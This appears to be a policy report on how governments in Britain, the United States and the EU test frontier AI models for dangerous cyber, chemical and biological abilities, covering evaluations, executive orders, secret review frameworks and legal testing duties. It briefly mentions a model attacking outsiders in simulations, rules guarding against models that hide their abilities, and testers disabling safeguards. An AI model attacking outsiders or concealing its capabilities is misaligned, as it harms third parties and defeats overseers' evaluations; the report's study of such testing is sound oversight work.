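Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which does not mention any help from Moonshot. Because the model was already available to use, the two institutes could learn a good deal about it without the company's permission.

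They compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed American models and with GLM-5.2, which until then had been the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The American models' average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

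Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. But Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

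The assessment gave defenders a rough warning within a week. With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anything from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders, and models faced no consequences for setting off alarms. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, presumably with the developers' help, but needed no such help with Kimi K3 because its safeguards barely interfered.

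The AI Security Institute (AISI) said it would repeat its usual cyber tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, but it had posted no follow-up on its blog by 26 October. Open weights would allow a much more thorough test, because AISI could retrain the model without asking its developer, Moonshot.

By contrast, AISI can examine a closed model before release only if the developer agrees. After release, AISI could use the public version like any other customer, but it would first have to get past the safeguards, and the developer would already have decided to launch. Consent therefore matters most for closed models, which are the strongest models and the only ones whose release anyone could still prevent.

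### Joint tests with other countries

Britain and the United States have tested models together since 2024, when they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's third shared exercise. Singapore led tests of whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and AISI led the cyber tests. The participants came from seven other countries and the European Commission, but not from the United States. Singapore's tests covered nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others graded their behaviour, and people checked the results. The agents used simulated tools, so an agent that agreed to send stolen money could not transfer any.

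The purpose was to improve testing methods, and the published results do not name the models. Such cooperation spreads skill without spreading dangerous models or files, and it would continue under a law that confined the riskiest tests to one country's institute. It would not replace access, because a participating government learns how to test an agent well but does not learn whether the next American model is safe.

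### Independence and its limits

AISI has no model to sell, and it combines AI researchers with people from the intelligence agencies, which a company would have trouble matching.

AISI's dependence on companies' goodwill could undo some of the benefit. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may fear losing early access to its next model. AISI has shown little sign of this so far. In the autumn of 2026 it published unflattering studies of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But AISI keeps much of its research private, so nobody outside the institute can tell whether it softened or withheld anything else.

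AISI also has little time for testing. It published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. It had probably started testing before the announcement, but its most intensive tests can take several weeks, and a voluntary tester has only as much time before launch as the company allows.

Proposals for AISI's future differ. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when it finds harm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead have AISI rely less on early access. They want it to support private testing firms, which Britain's national accreditation service could certify, and to do more research on ways of verifying companies' claims. Their plan would make AISI more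 useful if it failed to get access again, but AISI might find it harder to criticise the testing industry's work if it were also responsible for promoting that industry.

### What a monopoly would require

If AISI were the only permitted tester, it would need the powers the Ada Lovelace Institute describes, most importantly the power to delay a release. Without that power, a company forbidden to test its own model could release it untested.

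AISI would also need far more people. Stein and colleagues assumed a dozen people per threat. Testing one model for biology, chemistry and cyber would therefore take 36 people, so 100 technical staff could test two models at a time, with few left for other work. In the past, AISI tested about 15 models a year, not all of them fully. If developers also submitted six versions of each model while adjusting its safeguards, AISI would have 90 versions to test a year. Higher pay might help, but the people AISI needs could still earn more by building models.

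A sole tester would also have to give firmer answers. In 2024 AISI thought the science was too immature for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. It was no more confident in November 2026, when it warned Burnham in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If AISI were the only tester, developers would have no other findings to compare with its own. A second public team working separately could provide a check, but it would require still more staff.

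Even if Parliament created all of this, it might not confine much testing. It could require companies to submit a model to AISI before selling it in Britain, and they might comply, delay their British launch or not launch there at all. But it could not easily stop an American company from testing its own model in California. The ban would mainly affect Google DeepMind's staff in London and British evaluators such as Apollo Research.

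## Federal testing in the United States

Federal testing of AI models in the United States began with voluntary agreements, as AISI's did. During 2026 the White House and the security agencies took much more control of it. No law requires companies to submit their models, so the government has relied on agreements, requests and, in one case, export controls.

### CAISI's agreements

The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public results. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind,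 Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These added most of the leading developers that the early agreements had left out.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that Collin Burns had lost the job in April after four days and that Chris Fall had resigned in July after three months. Khanna said many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. The head of NIST became acting director, but the centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News.

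### The order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April made officials worry about AI models that are good at hacking. A draft executive order would have given agencies up to 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop reported that President Trump postponed the order in May, hours before its planned announcement. On 2 June he signed a version that shortened the limit to 30 days.

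*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

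Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, although people usually describe them as a period before release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so a launch could come well over 30 days after the government first gets the model. Even so, 30 days may allow only one thorough round of tests, with no time to retest after the developer fixes a problem.

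The order concerns only cyber abilities and leaves CAISI in a minor role. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not name CAISI or provide new money. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system will miss models if developers decline to take part, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

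### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 and had been on sale for a few days. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably distinguish foreign users from Americans. They returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

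The agencies had until August to finish the order's hacking tests, so Commerce could not have relied on a result from the completed system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the government's action the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. The article agrees with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

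The legal basis was also weak, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Commerce itself holds that potential access to controlled information does not count as releasing it, and the answers a model might give in future do not exist yet. Commerce could in principle have listed the model itself as a controlled item, but the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights was rescinded by the Trump administration in May 2025.

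The government was not a neutral judge of Anthropic either. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the two were fighting over the label in court.

OpenAI's experience two weeks later suggested that this was more than a quarrel with one company. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked it to start this way. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch,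 news came that the administration had approved a broad one.

### The August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials discussed the final version with them and several other companies the next day, but did not publish it.

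Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said it defines neither condition clearly. It appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. That spares open-weight developers a review, but some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. CAISI can still test the Chinese models without their developers' help once they are available, as it did with Kimi K3.

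Several bodies now share the federal work.

| Body | Role | What is secret |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | Most results since June |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop the hacking tests and set the threshold | The tests and the threshold, both classified |
| NSA director | Decides whether a model is covered | The assessments, unless the agencies share them with developers or researchers |
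| Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House | Receives the customer lists from which the government draws trusted partners | The partners' names |
| NNSA | Tests for nuclear weapons knowledge | The detailed results |

It is less clear who runs the hacking tests on new models. Nolan reports that a mixture of officials will carry out the reviews instead of a single agency. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so its staff may do some of this work.

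The framework does not replace company testing. Officials reportedly want to receive models as close to launch as possible, which is too late for the results to guide most of the training. A developer also needs some idea of its model's abilities to decide whether to approach the government, because the threshold is classified and officials decide whether to share it.

One reported provision comes close to confining testing to public institutions. During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If the limits applied to the developer's safety testers, then for up to 30 days the government could be the only body able to test a model fully. But the wording is vague, and the limits might allow safety work to continue.

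### Whether this is licensing

Critics call these measures licensing, by which they mean a licence to release a model rather than to test one. The order does not stop a company or an outside evaluator from eliciting dangerous capabilities, but a government that controls releases can still make its own tests the ones that matter most.

The criticism comes from both left and right. The liberal Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In its view, the export controls were an implicit threat to every developer, because OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the order set up an involuntary approval system in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute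 told Nolan that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

The government denies this. The order states that its section on testing does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. On the day Trump signed it, the White House wrote, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said that such oversight would harm free speech and innovation, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", as quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary design but worried about how the NSA would decide which models to examine.

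The government's case has some merit, because a true licensing system would make it illegal to release a model without approval, and no published rule does that. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully create such a system without authority from Congress and that the courts would quickly stop an attempt. But courts can step in only if someone sues, and a company that wants a smooth launch for its next model may prefer to accept an informal request rather than sue.

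For OpenAI in June, the process worked much like a licence. It is harder to say how far this applies to other developers, because the best-documented cases involve two companies in a single month. A better test would be whether a developer could release a covered model without offering it for review and face no consequences. If the government wanted to make reviews compulsory, it would already have some of what it needs. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that a mandatory system would need the kind of benchmark the order creates.

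### Reports that stopped

In June officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources who spoke to The Wall Street Journal (Amrith Ramkumar, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", 9 June, cited in Budd 2026; summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Officials feared that people could misuse advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons. Some in the administration objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Huston told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not confirm or deny the pause.

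CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July, so the pause was not total. But Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study these and publish its findings where appropriate. In November, after the framework was complete, ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

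CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. Closer ties might improve coordination between agencies, but they make it harder for CAISI to publish a result that embarrasses the White House.

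### Sixty pages withheld

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

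The refusal came in a letter dated 30 October, which the press reported in early November. The government withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter.

| Record | Pages | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
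| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality |

The index lists messages telling companies which partners could have a covered model early. The first is dated the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were approving early users more than a month before they finished the framework. The only record the government cited on its legal authority was the draft order.

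In August, a White House official defended keeping the framework private, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By the end of October, the government was arguing that releasing it could cause grave damage to national security. The government may have classified the document in the meantime, or it may have been worried about particular passages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed.

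Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the hacking tests leaked, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried the government. Naming trusted partners might show criminals who had early access to a powerful model. There seems to be much less reason to keep the public from knowing how the government chooses partners, what law it relies on, or how many models it has reviewed.

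Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Public Citizen and the R Street Institute both signed the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. The engineers who have to fix a model may therefore be unable to learn why it crossed the threshold.

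### DualChem and private builders

A government can control testing without having the staff to build its own tests. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, came from a partnership between CAISI and Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations for governments and businesses. They agreed to work together in February 2025, and Scale published the benchmark in October 2026.

According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject of the benchmark, DualChem. Experts assembled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, while earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests.

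Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered around half of the 600 questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models' assessments of how risky a question was often differed from those of experts. Models usually answered questions even when they identified that the answer might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

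These results are useful for checking safeguards but less informative about uplift. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the project was meant to study how much a model could help a novice, but the reported figures are models' scores on questions, not results from an uplift trial.

The division of labour combined Scale's skill in building tests with the government's knowledge of threats and ability to bring people together. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government must interpret the results and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could build similar tests for any other subject the government cared about. He was also promoting Scale's services, since the company would presumably welcome the work.

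A strict public monopoly would have ruled out this arrangement, because a private company both wrote the questions and tested the models with them. A law could treat Scale as an arm of the government while it worked on the project, but a private firm would still hold much of the expertise and some of the sensitive material. The government would also have to check that firm's ties to developers. Meta, itself an AI developer, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, a few months after the partnership began.

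NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is trying to develop some testing capacity of its own. In July it launched a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping questions private matters for both projects because a model trained on a test can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

### Proposals to strengthen the order

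The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a technical mistake, nobody outside the process can catch it. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres, which private organisations and universities run for the government, already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision.

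This would avoid one common conflict of interest, because the centres don't depend on money from AI developers and their contracts restrict outside work. It would be less effective against political pressure. The Defense Department, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. An assessor reviewing an Anthropic model would need protection from the department, for instance a fixed contract and a right to report disagreements to Congress.

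The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Without such criteria, in a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, the White House could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other party's committee. Published criteria would not prevent favouritism entirely, but a rejected applicant could cite them to contest the decision.

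Other proposals would limit the government's power to block a model. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and let companies challenge the decision in court. Congress could also overrule the decision. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills before Congress, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency could still leave the classified hacking tests to the NSA, if the agency could see the results and explain its decisions without revealing the tests.

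## The EU AI Act's duty on companies to test

The EU AI Act requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, which is close to the opposite of confining such testing to public institutions. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can fine a company that neglects this duty and can also test the model itself. The United States has no federal law requiring companies to do this testing.

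### Which models, and since when

The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could harm public health, safety or security on a large scale. The law presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the safety guidance expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute. The duty applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

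The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An amending law of July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) left those dates unchanged but postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

### What a company has to do

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The article does not mention biology or specify how hard a tester must try.

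Those details are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to satisfy the Commission in some other way, and most of the relevant companies have signed. Every signatory must examine whether its model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, running light tests during development and a full assessment before release.

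The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rules on elicitation. Testers must use at least state-of-the-art methods, match the abilities of likely attackers and guard against models that hide what they can do. Examples of elicitation include extra computing time, scaffolds and further training. The Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar standard, but under the EU rules a regulator can ask whether a company met it. The regulator may struggle to judge the answer, since the companies know the most about the state of the art.

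Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators before release and give them deep access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that a company is exempt if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for their findings, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

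Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report giving its results, how it elicited them and why it thinks the risk is acceptable. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers fully elicit the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, five random samples will contain no success 77% of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>). The code partly allows for this by requiring companies to add any run that shaped their view of the risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples.

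A company that finds the risk unacceptable must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has reduced the risk. The company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, using a safety margin in case its tests failed to bring out the model's full capabilities.

### The Commission's own tests

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying, if the documents the Office has requested are not enough. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

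The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical rules. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers. The Commission can demand the same access as the company's own staff, including to the weights and the computers that run the model. This probably covers access to a version of the model with reduced safeguards, although the regulation does not mention one. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logs, so that the company doesn't learn which questions the public testers ask.

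When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts those experts have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. This guards against conflicts of interest, but a strict reading would exclude experienced firms like Irregular. The Commission has some discretion, because the regulation only requires it to take such contracts into account.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or have a model withdrawn. In an emergency, it can block a model before opening formal proceedings if it sees initial evidence that the company has broken the law. AISI, which tests by agreement, has none of these powers.

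The evaluation unit has a small staff for its powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the number at 36. Stein and colleagues estimate that this is enough to test one model at a time for three threats.

### Letters, but no known test

There is no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92 by 6 December 2026. It prefers to begin with informal talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

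In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had been sent requests for information about the summer's cyber incidents. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

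The Act may not cover these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that come from developing a model, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do that. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open. If the Act does not cover such incidents, the EU requires companies to run dangerous tests but has little control over how safely they run them before release.

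Three civil society groups want the Commission to go further. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify test results, and to follow its letters with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Verifying results would help more than a fine, because it would expose weak testing.

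### California and New York

The two main American state laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using a model internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

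Such a law is only as strict as the companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54%. The researchers judged what companies promised, which may differ from what they do. Many of the promises used phrases such as "may consider", which make them hard to break. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may encourage them to write vague ones.

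California's law would be easier to reconcile with confining tests to public institutions than the EU Act would, because a company forbidden to run a test could rewrite its framework to leave the test out. California's law also has the advantage of explicitly covering internal use, which the EU Act may not cover because of its research exemption.

### If a state reserved biological testing

An EU member state probably could not, on its own, allow only public bodies to elicit dangerous biological abilities from AI models, because the AI Act applies directly and overrides conflicting national law. The United States could, but an American developer would then need to run tests to sell its model in Europe that would be illegal for it to run at home. The EU could also create the conflict by amending its own law.

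| Duty in the Act or the code | Under the ban | What would resolve the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art elicitation | The company could not do the biological part | The law counts a public body's test as the company's |
| Use outside evaluators before and after release | Private evaluators could not do biological work | A public body takes their place |
| Report results, methods and samples to the AI Office | The company would not have them | The public body reports directly |
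| Release the model only if the risk is acceptable | The company would lack the evidence | The public body shares its verdict and the reasons |
| Check that safeguards withstand attack | The company could not try to get dangerous answers | An exemption, or repeated tests by the public body |
| Report incidents and protect the weights | No conflict | Nothing |

The code excuses a company from the second duty if it cannot find outside evaluators after reasonable efforts. A ban on private testing would make them impossible to find, so the model could go on sale without any outside biological test unless a public body tested it.

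The simplest fix would be to exempt any test that another law requires. But the EU duty covers the companies with the most powerful models, so the exemption would free the developers whose work supporters of a ban would most want to restrict. The ban would then mainly stop smaller companies and independent researchers from testing.

A narrower exemption could let companies test their models on harmless substitutes. The code already lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of acceptable methods, which suits an arrangement like the one between NNSA and Anthropic. A company could test its model on harmless biology while a public body tested it on real threats. The AI Office would still have to decide whether the two sets of tests together met the standard.

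Otherwise the law would need a handover:

1. The company gives the public body a version with the fewest safeguards, early enough for the results to affect the release.
2. The public body tests it and sends the AI Office the results, with an account of how hard it tried.
3. The company receives enough detail to fix the problems.
4. The law specifies who is responsible if the test misses a danger.

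The code sets a small precedent for the second step by letting outside evaluators tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had. Article 55 also lets companies show that they comply by "alternative adequate means", so the Commission might be able to accept a public body's test without new legislation. But the code calls for tests throughout development, and the public body would have to keep pace with that schedule. An American body might also refuse to send sensitive biological results to the AI Office, which would then have to trust the body's conclusion without seeing the evidence or repeat the tests under Article 92.

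A rule that allowed only government employees to run tests would exclude even the private experts the Commission may appoint for its own tests. A European version would therefore have to treat those experts as part of the public body while they worked for it.

### Results before and after safeguards

A less drastic way to involve governments is to make companies tell them more. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, propose that companies test each model without its safeguards and with them, and give both sets of results to approved government bodies. The best response depends on both results, because the first test estimates what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model, and the second checks whether the safeguards work.

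| | The protected model refuses dangerous requests | The protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before the next model |
| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Restrict access and guard the weights | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

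Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They had no unrestricted versions of the models, so they estimated ability from chemistry questions that the models rarely refused. GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% right, so a report on ability alone would have made them look equally risky. But GPT-4o complied with about half of a set of more openly dangerous requests, while o1 complied with no more than 15%.

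The set had only 39 requests, so GPT-4o's true compliance rate could plausibly be 16 points higher or lower. The gap between the models is still too wide to be chance. The verdicts are much less secure, because they depend on the limit officials set. With a limit of 60% on the chemistry questions, GPT-4o and o1 are both too capable, but with a limit of 80%, all four models pass. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) describes its thresholds as arbitrary, so the proposal would leave governments to set their own.

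One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model cannot do harm or that its safeguards will stop it from doing so. Bowen and colleagues reply that the result of testing the other claim helps people prepare for the next model. That seems right when models improve every few months, because safeguards that fail harmlessly on a weak model may be used next on a dangerous one.

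Another objection, more relevant to confinement, is that a company without an unrestricted version would have to make one for the report, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues would rely on tight security and restricted access to prevent this. The extra danger is small for companies that follow the EU code, since they need such a version for elicitation anyway. If a small developer has weak security, it would be safer for a public body to make and test the unrestricted version.

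The EU has already adopted part of the proposal. The final code keeps the comparison of risks with and without safeguards that Bowen and colleagues praised in a draft. But under the code, companies compare risks rather than report two sets of scores on the same test, and they can weigh risks in ways that are hard to check. Including both sets of scores would make the report more useful and cost little.

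The proposal would give governments much of the information they would get from a public monopoly on testing, without stopping anyone else from testing. It would not reveal whether a company had tried hard enough in its tests, which is why Bowen and colleagues also want government testers to have access to the unrestricted models. The proposal would also need to define "approved", since each recipient adds a risk of leaks. Most governments need only the scores and a description of the method. The transcripts could stay with the company and one or two public testers equipped to protect them.

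## Licensing testers by law

The EU requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. In Britain, however, a tester who checks whether a model will produce child sexual abuse images may commit an offence if it does, because the law bans making or possessing such images, including AI-generated ones. Parliament responded by letting ministers name organisations that may run these tests.

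### Britain's authorised testers

Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained in the *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the law either blocked companies from this testing or exposed them to serious legal risk. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked. The government's new clauses let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences they might commit during a test. These offences involve child abuse images, advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

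The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks abuse images online, as examples of possible authorised testers. Authorised testers could examine a model before its release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making or possessing software built to generate abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Act gives the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, a defence when they are doing official work. Private testers will need a minister's permission. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that ministers may let "relevant organisations" possess such software for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what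 it can do. The Act leaves the detailed conditions to regulations, so Britain does not yet offer a security standard that other countries could copy.

It is unclear whether the testing defence was in force by December 2026. An August copy of the Act still marked the software offence as awaiting a start date. In July the law firm DWF told police forces in *Crime and Policing Act* that some parts of the Act depended on further regulations. Private testers have no new protection until ministers make the regulations and authorise somebody.

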